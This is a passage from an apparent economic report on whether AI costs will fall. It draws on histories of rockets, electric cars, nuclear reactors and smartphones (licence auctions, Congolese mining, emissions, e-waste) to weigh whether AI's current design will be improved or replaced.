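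Over many attempts, the model produces Wright's law with *α* = 1/(*γd*), where *d* is the number of components that each change affects, including the one the engineer picked, and *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If *γ* is 1, the learning rate is 50% when *d* is 1, about 21% when *d* is 3, and 7% when *d* is 10. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate. If some components are more interconnected than others, the slowest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost, and the technology then improves in occasional jumps.

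*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) adds a second trait, which is how much builders have to adapt the technology to each place. It compares 12 low-carbon technologies and finds that simple, standard products such as solar panels had the fastest learning, while complex, customised ones such as nuclear plants had the slowest. In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested asking whether replacing one part would force engineers to change the rest. For example, a phone will work with a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine may fall apart if it is given longer blades.

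Schmidt added that a simple product can become cheaper when its manufacturing process is complicated. A solar panel takes hundreds of manufacturing steps, and engineers can improve each one. A stone axe takes about five, so there is little left to learn. Much of the saving in solar panels came from slicing the silicon more thinly and wasting less of it.

Makers of small products also get more chances to experiment. A manufacturer can try a new way of cutting silicon one week and measure the result the next. A reactor builder may have to wait years to try a new idea in the next plant, and longer to find out whether it worked.

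Raw materials can limit how far a technology's cost falls. Coal cost about the same in 2013 as in 1890, after inflation, so experience at building coal plants could never make their electricity cheaper than the fuel. Suppose materials make up 20% of a product's starting cost and never get cheaper, while the rest of the cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. After ten doublings, the product costs 29% of the original amount, rather than the 11% it would cost if materials had become cheaper at the same rate.

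Regulation's effect on costs is harder to assess. Rules that change during construction can force builders to redo finished work, but costs rose even in France, where the rules were stable.

These explanations share a weakness because researchers developed them already knowing which technologies had become cheap. Malhotra describes the classification as a heuristic, and he and Schmidt ask researchers to find a consistent way to measure complexity. Technologies can also change category, as wind turbines did when manufacturers moved from many local designs to standard platforms.

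### Where AI fits

AI depends on chips, data centres and models, which have different traits. Chips resemble solar panels in that manufacturers make them in huge numbers to a standard design, through a long process with many steps to improve. However, the cost of building a chip plant doubles about every four years, according to Rock's law, a rule of thumb described in *The real cost of sequencing*. A chipmaker can still spread that cost over millions of chips, while a company that builds a reactor has to recover its cost from that one reactor's electricity.

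Data centres combine rows of identical machines, which owners can replace one rack at a time, with buildings, cooling and grid connections that have to suit the site and depend on local workers and permits. Those site-specific conditions also made nuclear construction vulnerable. In McNerney's model, the components that improve slowly come to dominate a technology's cost. If chips get much cheaper and construction and electricity don't, construction and electricity could dominate the cost of AI.

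AI models are the hardest to classify. Developers can copy a finished model for almost nothing, and they can test many ideas cheaply on small versions. Both traits favour a rapid fall in the cost of a fixed task. Training the largest model is more like building a reactor, because it is a rare and very expensive project, and methods that worked at a smaller scale may fail. There is therefore more reason to expect a fall in the cost of a fixed task than in the cost of training the largest models.

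### How much early expense should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. In its simplest form:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of ambitious technologies become cheap, which means odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that 95% of those technologies start out expensive, as do 98% of those that never become cheap. Learning that a new technology is expensive then multiplies the odds that it will become cheap by 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.97, which lowers the estimate only from 30% to 29%.

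Now suppose observers track its unit cost for five years, and that the cost falls steeply in that time for 60% of the technologies that eventually become cheap and 10% of those that don't. The other 40% of successes are included to allow for long stalls, like that of steam power in Lancashire.

| What observers learn | Chance if it will become cheap | Chance if it won't | New estimate that it will become cheap |
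|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 30% |
| It is expensive at first | 95% | 98% | 29% |
| Its unit cost then falls steeply | 60% | 10% | 71% |
| Its unit cost does not fall steeply | 40% | 90% | 16% |

AI's early expense therefore barely changes the odds that it will succeed. Critics who take it as a sign of failure read too much into it, and so do defenders who find it reassuring because steam engines were once expensive. The defenders' examples show that successful technologies usually start out expensive, but defenders would also need to show that failed technologies usually don't.

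The reason a technology is expensive is more informative than the expense itself. Concorde was expensive partly because of drag that practice could not remove, whereas solar panels were expensive partly because factories made few of them and wasted silicon. Someone who knew these reasons in advance could have started with very different odds of each technology becoming cheap.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thinks AI's traits are closer to those of solar panels might start at 60% rather than 30%. By the same calculation, their estimate would rise to 90% after a steep fall in unit cost and drop to 39% without one. The 90% is probably too high, because a technology with those traits is more likely to show a falling cost for a few years even if it eventually fails.

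The calculation also requires data on costs rather than prices. Companies can cut prices by selling at a loss, and a company with a failing technology may be especially tempted to. If 40% of failures showed a steep fall in price for this reason, instead of 10%, the same five-year record would raise the estimate only from 29% to 38%.

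## Whether the first design was improved or replaced

During a long fall in costs, buyers may have switched from one product to another, even if the record looks like one product getting steadily cheaper. This matters for the argument about AI because those who call it immature and those who call it flawed could both be right. The approach may be sound but the current design poor, and costs may stay high until somebody replaces that design. Something like this happened with rockets and electric cars.

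### Rockets that flew again and rockets that were cheap to build

*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) estimates the cost of 4,405 space launches. In 2024 dollars, the average cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to roughly $20,000 in the early 1970s. It then stayed about level until the early 1990s, and by 2025 it had fallen to $3,868.

NASA's Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, was supposed to save money by flying the same vehicle many times. Jones (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, puts its launch cost at $61,700 per kilogram in 2018 dollars, more than three times the average for 1970 to 2000. Refurbishing it between flights was very expensive. Launch operations also needed about 10,000 contractors and 1,000 civil servants, whom NASA had to pay however rarely the Shuttle flew.

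SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew in 2010. By 2018 the company was advertising a launch for $62 million, or about $2,700 per kilogram at the rocket's maximum load. That is less than a twentieth of the Shuttle's cost and about a seventh of the 1970–2000 average. The comparison favors SpaceX, because it sets a price against a cost and assumes a maximum load, which few flights carry. The Shuttle also did more than a Falcon 9, which needs a separate capsule to take cargo to the International Space Station. Jones finds that the cost of delivering cargo there fell only fourfold.

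The sevenfold drop in launch costs came almost entirely from a simpler rocket and cheaper manufacturing, although reusable boosters usually get the credit. In *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960*, Terzi names "the advent of reusability at scale" as one of two main causes, along with the growth of commercial spaceflight after the Cold War. But SpaceX did not fly a used booster until 2017, and Jones wrote in 2018 that reuse had not yet reduced costs. The Falcon 9's first stage has nine identical engines, and SpaceX made most of the parts itself, estimating that a dollar's worth of its own work would cost three to five dollars from a subcontractor. NASA's cost model predicted that developing the rocket under traditional contracts would cost $1,383 million, while SpaceX spent about $443 million.

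Reuse then lowered SpaceX's own costs further. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, reports that the first stage accounts for 60% to 70% of the cost of manufacturing a rocket. The other 30% to 40% would remain even if the first stage lasted forever and never needed repairs, so reusing it can cut the manufacturing cost per flight by a factor of about three at most. The investment newsletter LongYield estimates that a flight now costs SpaceX less than $28 million when the first stage has already flown many times. If so, reuse has roughly halved the cost of a launch, as Jones expected. However, a rocket carries less cargo when its first stage has to save fuel for landing.

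Customers have seen little of that saving. LongYield gives a 2026 list price of about $74 million, close to the 2018 price after inflation. SpaceX used many of its cheap flights itself. In 2025, 123 of its 165 Falcon launches carried satellites for its own Starlink internet service.

Terzi and Nicoli also separated the savings within each family of rockets from those that came from switching between families. Suppose one rocket costs $20,000 per kilogram and another $4,000. If the cheaper one's share of the cargo rises from a quarter to three-quarters, the average cost falls from $16,000 to $8,000, although neither rocket has become cheaper. Before 1995, switching accounted for the whole fall in launch costs, and costs within families rose. Since 1995, both have contributed, but switching has contributed more.

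The learning rates differ in the same way. Each doubling of the total cargo launched cut the average cost by about 21% across all rockets, but by only about 6% within a family of rockets. Over ten doublings, costs would fall by 91% at the first rate and 46% at the second. Existing rockets therefore became cheaper with experience much more slowly than the record for rockets as a whole would suggest.

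The Falcon 9 still throws away its upper stage. SpaceX is developing Starship to land both stages. Charting the Rubicon, a newsletter that analysed the company's share prospectus, calculates an implied target of about $185 per kilogram. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports that Starship delays topped the company's list of risks in May, after three consecutive test failures.

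### Electric cars and the wrong battery

In 1900, American manufacturers built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 cars with internal combustion engines, according to census figures in Rhodes (2014), *Car Wars*. Electric cars were quiet and clean and needed no hand crank, but they ran on lead-acid batteries, which were very heavy for the energy they held. The Electric Vehicle Company planned a fleet of 12,000 electric taxis and built about 2,000. Their batteries weighed a ton and needed changing after each trip, and the company defaulted in 1907.

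Thomas Edison announced in 1901 that he was close to a much better battery. When it reached the market in 1909, it was only somewhat better than lead-acid batteries and more expensive. David Kirsch, a historian of the electric car, thinks the announcement hurt electric car sales, because people who expected a much better battery delayed buying an electric car or bought a petrol one.

Petrol cars improved faster than electric cars. Ford sold the Model T for about $850 in 1908 and $600 in 1912, when an electric roadster cost about $1,750, according to Curbed's *A brief history of electric cars* (2017). That year, Cadillac began selling cars with an electric starter. Its small motor, powered by a lead-acid battery, replaced the hand crank, which had been one of the petrol car's worst problems.

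Economic historians disagree about how much the battery was to blame. In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) use data on more than 36,000 car models from 1895 to 1942 and point to the lack of electricity outside cities. In an article for Scientific American, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they say electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not more for the same performance, and could travel about 90 miles on a charge in the 1910s. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports their estimate that electric cars might have won 68% to 79% of the market if the grid had developed twenty years earlier.

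That estimate comes from a simulation. More power lines would not have made batteries charge faster. Rhodes gives a typical range of 40 to 60 miles, followed by many hours of charging, and the rich men who bought most of the early cars wanted to tour the countryside. Taalbi and Nielsen think the most likely alternative history had electric cars in the cities and petrol cars elsewhere. An earlier grid might have kept electric cars in use, but they would still have needed better batteries to replace petrol cars on long journeys.

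The better battery for electric cars came from portable electronics, whose buyers would pay a lot for a light battery. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for that market in 1991. According to Isegoria's *Better Batteries, Same Range*, the better early lead-acid batteries stored 20 to 40 watt-hours per kilogram, while those in the first mass-market lithium-ion cars stored about 140. A 60-kilowatt-hour battery would weigh two tonnes at 30 watt-hours per kilogram, more than many whole cars, but about 430 kilograms at 140.

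Lithium-ion batteries were also expensive at first. McKerracher, in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, reports that the average price of a pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. At those prices, a 60-kilowatt-hour pack went from about $88,000 to $6,500. Some of the fall came from another change of design. Packs that use lithium iron phosphate average $81 per kilowatt-hour, against $128 for those that use nickel, manganese and cobalt, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). BloombergNEF also credits factory overcapacity and fierce competition for the latest fall, so part of it may reflect lower profits for manufacturers.

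Every electric car on sale in 1912 was flawed. The technology was also immature, but it took about a century to show that it could be improved enough, longer than any investor in the Electric Vehicle Company could have waited.

### Two tests for a costly design

Historians of technology have two concepts that might help to tell, before the event, whether a design needs improving or replacing.

Thomas Hughes, in *Networks of Power* (1983), borrowed the term "reverse salient" from military history, where it means a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. He used it for the part of a technical system that holds back the rest. Edison's first power stations supplied direct current at about 110 volts, and the cost of copper wire kept their customers within about a mile. Delivering the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current, which cuts the energy lost in the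 wire to a hundredth because the loss depends on the square of the current. But engineers had no practical way to raise the voltage of direct current for transmission and lower it again for the customer. Edison saved some copper with a better arrangement of wires. His rivals switched to alternating current, whose voltage a transformer can easily change, and their system eventually replaced his.

Hughes concluded that when engineers can't fix a reverse salient (a part that holds back the rest of the system) within the existing system, the solution may be a rival system. This suggests finding the part that causes most of the cost and asking whether engineers can replace it and keep the rest. They could do this with the electric car, because a lithium-ion battery can drive much the same kind of motor as early batteries did, but not with Edison's network.

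In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), Edward Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for cases where science shows that a design that still works well will fail under future conditions, or that a very different one would do much better. In the 1930s, propeller aircraft were still setting records. But the tip of a propeller moves through the air faster than the aircraft does, and propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany worked on jet engines before propellers had reached this limit in practice. The corresponding test for AI is whether well-established science predicts that the current design will fail at the scale its builders are planning.

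This second test can give false alarms, and a predicted limit is credible only if the conditions it assumes are fixed really are. The American committee that dismissed the aircraft gas turbine in 1940 also thought it had found a physical limit. Rebecca Henderson showed in 1995 that experts had repeatedly predicted limits to printing circuits onto chips with light, and that engineers had repeatedly passed them. The experts had assumed that lenses and other components would stay much the same.

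### How a worse design can win

The better design need not win in the end, although so far it has. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist Brian Arthur (1983), showed this by modelling buyers who choose between two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. His examples included steam, electric and petrol cars.

Suppose half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, and that each gets 2 extra units of value from their favourite. Each earlier sale of a technology adds 0.1 units to its value for everyone. Once A is more than 20 sales ahead, even people who prefer B will choose A, and B never sells again, an outcome economists call lock-in. Because buyers arrive in random order, one technology will eventually get that far ahead by luck, on average after roughly 400 sales.

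In that version neither technology is better overall. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, sets out another in which B starts badly but improves faster:

| Earlier buyers of the same technology | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first buyer chooses technology A, which makes A more attractive to the next buyer, and nobody ever buys technology B. After 90 sales, each new buyer gets 19 units of value from A, but would have gotten 31 from B if the earlier buyers had chosen it. High early cost can therefore prevent the better technology from being adopted. People who defend expensive young technologies thus have reason to worry about AI's rivals as well as about AI.

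Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that somebody could make money by preventing this. In the example, B's owner could pay each of the first 20 buyers enough to make B as good for them as A. That would cost 63 units, while the ninety-first buyer alone would gain 12, so the owner could recover the subsidy by charging later buyers more. But the plan works only if somebody owns B and knows it will improve faster. Puffert points out that people rarely have such foresight about new and unproven techniques.

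The best-known claim of lock-in for an expensive technology concerns nuclear power. Most of the world's reactors use ordinary, or "light", water as a coolant. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that this type was probably inferior to others but dominated because it was adopted early and heavily developed. The US Navy had developed it for submarines, which need compact reactors, so the design had a head start when power companies began buying reactors.

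Britain's experience doesn't clearly support either side. In the 1960s its government chose a British gas-cooled reactor over the American light-water type. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme* recounts the economist David Henderson's 1977 estimate that this choice had lost the country up to £2.1 billion. That suggests light water was the better purchase, but Cowan's theory also predicts that the design with more experience behind it will be cheaper. Henderson's estimate also assumed that light-water reactors would be cheap. His figures imply that Sizewell B, the light-water reactor Britain later built, should have cost about £800 million in 1987 prices, but it cost £2 billion.

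The choice of reactor may not affect a nuclear plant's construction cost much. Vernon, who writes about energy technology, estimates that the reactor accounts for only about 25% of that cost. If so, a rival type at half the price would have cut the total by about an eighth. Lock-in therefore probably doesn't explain why nuclear plants stayed expensive, even if it explains which reactor won.

### The hardware lottery

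The computer scientist Sara Hooker applied a similar idea to AI in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She uses the term for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Unsuitable hardware held back neural networks for decades. Researchers had the main training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at the huge numbers of simultaneous multiplications it needs. Graphics processors, developed for video games, were good at them. Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, another team did similar work with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

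The transformer won what Hooker calls the hardware lottery because it can process all the words of a training text at once, which keeps a graphics processor busy. Older LSTM networks had to process the words in order. Chipmakers now design chips for transformers, so a new method that needs a different kind of calculation will look slow and expensive however good it is. Hooker's claim is difficult to test because nobody builds the hardware needed to show what a losing idea could do. Neural networks overcame this disadvantage only because another industry happened to pay for the chips they needed, as one later did for the electric car's battery.

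### The parts of AI that engineers have already replaced

AI seems to be doing well by Hughes's test so far, because engineers have replaced or shrunk several of its most expensive parts without abandoning neural networks.

Early large language models used the whole model for every token. A "mixture-of-experts" model instead divides much of the network into sections called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 6%, for any one token. Running it still requires enough memory to hold all 671 billion.

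*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model on a test of difficult science questions, using models that anyone can download. Mixture-of-experts models gave the best value at higher accuracy, while traditional "dense" models, which use every parameter every time, were better value at the lowest accuracy. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the mixture-of-experts design caused the saving, because the models that used it were often newer and had other improvements.

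Another technique, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers. Developers have also trained models to reason more briefly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Token use fell about ninefold, but the total cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost more.

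Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the savings from distillation may be smaller in ordinary use. The small model also needs a large one to learn from, so distillation can make it cheap to match the best earlier models without reducing the cost of building the next large one.

Constant's test gives a less reassuring result, because the original transformer had a presumptive anomaly, a failure that could be predicted before it happened. Its attention mechanism compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Anyone could see from this that very long documents would require too much computation, although attention worked well for short ones. Engineers have been able to deal with the problem one layer at a time, by making attention skip most of the comparisons or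 by replacing it in some layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers.

According to the fourth-power rule of Thompson and his co-authors, halving a model's error takes at least 16 times as much computing. This rule is the best candidate for a presumptive anomaly in the approach, but it is weaker than the case against the propeller. Whittle and von Ohain had a specific alternative that avoided the propeller's problem. The known way around the fourth-power rule is to specify in advance which factors matter, and nobody knows all of those factors for most of what people ask of AI.

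### What the critics would put in its place

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to replace word prediction with a "world model" that learns, largely from video, what is likely to happen next. He argues that a system trained mainly on text will never understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. His version, called JEPA, predicts a simplified description of the missing or future part of a scene instead of every pixel, so it doesn't waste computing on details such as the movement of each leaf.

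In 2025, Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop, learned from more than a million hours of video. After also learning from about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects. LeCun then left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company developing world models. But JEPA is still a large neural network that learns from a great deal of data, so in this report's terms LeCun is proposing a new design and keeping the approach.

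Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, would change more. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. Many people quote the essay in defence of ever larger language models, but Sutton disagrees with them. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models imitate what people have written, and that a better system would have goals and keep learning from the results of its own actions.

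If an AI system kept learning while in use, its owner might not need to pay for a new model every time the world changed. The part holding this design back is the learning itself. In 2024, Sutton and several colleagues showed in *Nature* that standard neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn if training continues for long enough. In their experiments, they prevented this by regularly resetting a few little-used parts of the network. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a general system as capable as today's language models.

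Some researchers propose changing only how models generate text. Diffusion language models start with a rough or blank passage and refine many tokens at once, while ordinary models add one at a time. Inception Labs began selling a diffusion model in 2025, marketing it mainly for its speed.

By late 2026, none of these alternatives had displaced transformer-based language models in general use. That is weak evidence against them, since under both Arthur's model and the hardware lottery, a newcomer will look worse at first even if it is better. Investors in LeCun's company are paying the early costs of a rival, as Liebowitz and Margolis said investors would, which is evidence against complete lock-in. Developers of language models have also adopted some of the critics' ideas, and now use a great deal of reinforcement learning after the first stage of training. If that continues, historians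 may struggle to say whether the first design of AI was improved or replaced, as they do with the high-pressure steam engine.

For data centre owners, whether a new AI design runs on their existing hardware matters more than whether it is called an improvement or a replacement. World models and diffusion models run on the same graphics processors as transformers, so a change to either would leave most of today's data centres useful. A design that needed a different kind of chip could leave owners with obsolete equipment, as alternating current did to the owners of Edison's direct-current power stations.

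## What the smartphone cost in development, networks, minerals and waste

People often cite the smartphone as a model for AI, because it began as a gadget for the rich and billions of people now carry one. Handsets became cheaper, but people also had to pay for the networks, mine the metals and deal with the discarded phones.

### The price of a handset

The first handheld mobile phone to go on sale was the DynaTAC 8000X. Motorola Solutions says it took more than ten years and $100 million to develop. The phone sold for $3,995 in 1983, which TechSpot puts at more than $12,500 in 2025 dollars. Cooper Hewitt's museum record *DynaTAC 8000x Mobile Phone* says it needed ten hours of charging for 35 minutes of talk.

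Thirty years later, Nokia's basic 105 model cost about $20, or $28 in 2025 dollars, and could make calls for more than twelve hours. The price of a handset that could make calls had fallen by about 99.8%, or 18% a year, which is much faster than the cost of steam power fell but much slower than the price of integrated circuits did.

The best smartphones became more expensive even as the price of a given set of features fell. The first iPhone cost $499 or $599 in 2007, roughly $775 or $930 in 2025 dollars. The market research firm IDC forecasts in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) that Apple's new folding iPhone will sell for more than $2,550 on average. But the 2007 iPhone lacked satellite navigation, video recording and apps from other companies. In 2025, manufacturers shipped 173 million smartphones that cost less than $100, and most of them had all three.

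Cheap smartphones are now disappearing because AI data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips. Baburajan (2026), in *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*, reports IDC's forecast that the average price will reach $682 in 2027, up from about $455 in 2025. Memory's share of a low-end phone's component cost has risen from 20% in late 2025 to 54% now. If the other parts still cost the same, the components cost about 74% more in total than in late 2025.

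The rise in the average price exaggerates how much individual phones' prices have risen, though. IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027. If those phones cost $120 on average, losing that many would raise the overall average to about $589 even if no phone's price changed. That would account for more than half of the forecast increase. The same shift helps explain why revenue rose 3% in the third quarter of 2026 while shipments fell 19%, as reported in *Global smartphone revenue rises despite sharp shipment decline* (Lee, 2026).

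IDC says the era of the cheap smartphone is over, though it also expects the memory supply to stabilise in 2028. Whether or not cheap phones return, phone makers' four decades of experience did not protect buyers from higher prices when another industry was willing to pay more for the same memory.

### The licences that ruined their buyers

The first iPhone came with a two-year contract that cost at least $60 a month. A customer who bought the cheaper model therefore paid $499 for the phone and about $1,440 to the network operator, nearly three-quarters of the total.

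Operators need masts and the right to use a band of radio frequencies. In 2000, European governments began to auction licences for third-generation (3G) networks, which were meant to bring the internet to phones. The British auction raised £22.5 billion, or about 2.5% of gross national product (Binmore and Klemperer, 2002, *The Biggest Auction Ever*). The totals below come from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency (*Outcome of 3G mobile licence auctions*). The last column divides them by each country's population at the time.

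| Country | Month in 2000 | Licences sold | Raised ($ billion) | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | April | 5 | 35.4 | $600 |
| Netherlands | July | 5 | 2.5 | $160 |
| Germany | August | 6 | 46.3 | $560 |
| Italy | October | 5 | 10.1 | $180 |
| Austria | November | 6 | 0.7 | $90 |
| Switzerland | December | 4 | 0.1 | $17 |

The technology was the same everywhere, so these differences can't reflect what it cost to provide. Investors were losing enthusiasm for telecoms during 2000, and some auctions had very little competition, such as Switzerland's, which had four bidders for four licences.

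The British and German licence prices proved far too high. BT had spent more than £9 billion on licences in the two countries. Information Age's *Mm02 to write off £6bn over 3G* reports that mmO2, the mobile business BT had spun off, planned to write off up to £6 billion. mmO2 later reported a loss of £10.2 billion, which 4NI says the company blamed on overpaying for 3G. Telefónica of Spain and Sonera of Finland gave up on 3G in Germany and wrote off the €8.4 billion they had paid for a licence two years earlier, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Blackbird's *Phone groups write off €8.4bn 3G investment* (2002).

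The bidders had the kind of roadmap that Covello said AI lacked, and it was broadly correct, but people started using the internet on their phones several years later than the bidders had assumed. In 2013, when smartphones were already widespread, Britain's auction of 4G licences raised only about £2.3 billion.

Licence fees differ from most early costs because they moved money from shareholders to taxpayers without using up labour or materials. The National Audit Office concluded in *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001) that the high fees would not necessarily hold back services. The reasoning is that a fee already paid should not affect later decisions. If £300 million of new masts would earn an operator £500 million, it should build them whether its licence cost £4 billion or nothing.

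This works only if the operator can still borrow the £300 million. The Irish Times' *German 3G pie may prove tasty but costly* reports that German regulators had to relax their terms to let operators share parts of their networks, and that the smaller companies said sharing would halve the cost of building a network.

Operators have also had to rebuild their networks about once a decade. In 2024 their trade association, the GSMA, expected them to invest about $1.5 trillion between 2023 and 2030, mostly in 5G. That would average almost $190 billion a year, four decades after the DynaTAC.

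### Tantalum and the war in Congo

Phones contain tantalum, a metal used in capacitors, which store charge and steady the current. Demand for electronics was rising in 2000, and capacitor makers who feared a shortage ordered more tantalum than they needed. The US Geological Survey put the price of the ore at $34 a pound in 1999, $220 in 2000 and $37 in 2001.

Some of the ore came from the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where people dig it by hand and call it coltan. The country was at war, and a United Nations panel estimated in 2001 that the Rwandan army, which occupied part of the region, had made at least $250 million from coltan in eighteen months.

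The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra later surveyed villages in eastern Congo about those years. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so when its price rose, armed groups settled at the mines and taxed the output. Gold is easy to hide, so they taxed the villages where miners spent their earnings. Households were better off where an armed group had settled to collect taxes, probably because the group had a reason to protect the people it taxed.

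### Whether the conflict-minerals rule helped miners

In 2010, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 1502 requires companies listed in the United States to investigate and disclose whether the tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold in their products comes from Congo or its neighbours. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces it, expected initial compliance to cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion. Many buyers found it easier to avoid Congolese minerals than to trace them, although the law did not ban them. Congo's president also suspended mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011.

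The Enough Project, which campaigned for the law, reported in 2014 that armed groups and soldiers had left two-thirds of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that researchers had surveyed.

Studies of people living nearby found much worse effects. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) found that infants in villages near the affected mines became more than twice as likely to die, probably because families had less money for food and health care. Parker and Vadheim (2017) found that armed groups looted civilians more often and fought more over areas with gold mines. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) estimated that in places with an average number of gold mines, battles became 44% more common and looting 51% more common.

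These findings can all be true. An armed group that can no longer tax coltan may leave the mine and start robbing people, or move to an area with gold. Sánchez de la Sierra's results make that more plausible. It is harder to blame the harm on the US law alone, because the Congolese president's ban stopped the same trade and began only two months after the law passed.

The evidence that the law eventually brought peace is weak. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found no evidence that it had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and some evidence that violence had spread around informal gold mines. In April that year, the M23 rebel group captured Rubaya, one of the world's largest sources of coltan. UN experts estimated that the group was soon collecting about $800,000 a month in taxes there.

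Cobalt mining, which section 1502 does not cover, raises the problem of child labor. Phone batteries generally contain cobalt, and Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's supply, mostly in the south, far from the fighting. In 2016, Amnesty International and the Congolese group Afrewatch traced cobalt from mines where children worked to the suppliers of major electronics brands. They cited a UNICEF estimate that about 40,000 children worked in mines of all kinds across southern Congo in 2014. Many electric cars now use batteries without cobalt, but phone makers have been slower to switch because those batteries take up more space for the same energy.

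The price of tantalum returned to normal within a year, as we would expect of a scarce material that buyers have to pay for. The harm to miners did not fall in the same way, because phones can get cheaper without the mines that supply their metal getting any safer.

### Emissions from the handset and the network

Most of a modern smartphone's own emissions come from making it. Apple's environmental reports put manufacturing at around four-fifths of the total for recent models. They estimate lifetime emissions of 45 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for the iPhone 4 in 2010, 95 for the iPhone 6 in 2014, 72 for the iPhone 11 in 2019 and 56 for the iPhone 16 in 2024. Some of the fall after 2014 comes from Apple's suppliers buying renewable electricity, and phones also became more powerful over the same period. A 2023 study summarised in Ericsson's *Embodied carbon emissions from user devices*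 found major gaps in how manufacturers report emissions from their supply chains.

Weight is a poor guide to where those emissions come from. *Life cycle assessment of a smartphone* lists parts for a Sony model that total 143 grams. The circuit boards and chips weigh only 13 grams, though chips take a great deal of energy to make. The headset, charger, cable, documentation and packaging weigh 275 grams, nearly twice as much as the phone. Manufacturers have since stopped including most of those accessories.

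Manufacturing causes most of a phone's emissions, so the easiest way to reduce its average yearly emissions is to keep it longer. If making a phone emits 45 kilograms and charging it emits 4 kilograms a year, a phone that lasts two years accounts for 26.5 kilograms a year, while one that lasts three accounts for 19, or 28% less.

Smartphones' total emissions depend as much on how many are sold as on how they are designed. About 1.27 billion were shipped in 2025. At 60 kilograms of greenhouse gases each, they would emit 76 million tonnes over their lives, or about 0.14% of annual global emissions. That is small for something so useful, but the estimate leaves out the network. Grubler, Wilson and colleagues, in *A Low Energy Demand Scenario for meeting the 1.5°C Target*, cite an estimate that mobile phones accounted for 93 terawatt-hours of electricity use in 2010, with only 10% going to the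 handsets.

Networks became much more efficient after that. Pihkola and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Finland's mobile networks used about 12.3 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte of data in 2010 and 0.3 in 2017, a 41-fold improvement. The world's mobile data traffic grew about 48-fold over the same period, according to the equipment maker Cisco. If every country's networks had improved as fast as Finland's, together they would still have used nearly a fifth more electricity in 2017 than in 2010.

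Energy per gigabyte also makes progress look faster than it is, because a mast uses much of its electricity whether or not anyone is connected. A mast that draws a steady kilowatt uses 24 kilowatt-hours a day. If its daily traffic grows from 24 gigabytes to 240, its energy use per gigabyte falls from 1 kilowatt-hour to 0.1, even though the equipment hasn't changed.

### What happens to old phones

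The world threw away 34 million tonnes of electronic equipment in 2010 and 62 million tonnes in 2022, according to ITU and UNITAR's *The global E-waste Monitor 2024* (2024). The amount that official systems collected and recycled rose from 8 million tonnes to 13.8 million, but its share of the total fell from about 24% to 22%. The waste with no record of proper treatment grew from 26 million tonnes to 48 million. The report projects 82 million tonnes of waste in 2030, with a recycling rate of 20%.

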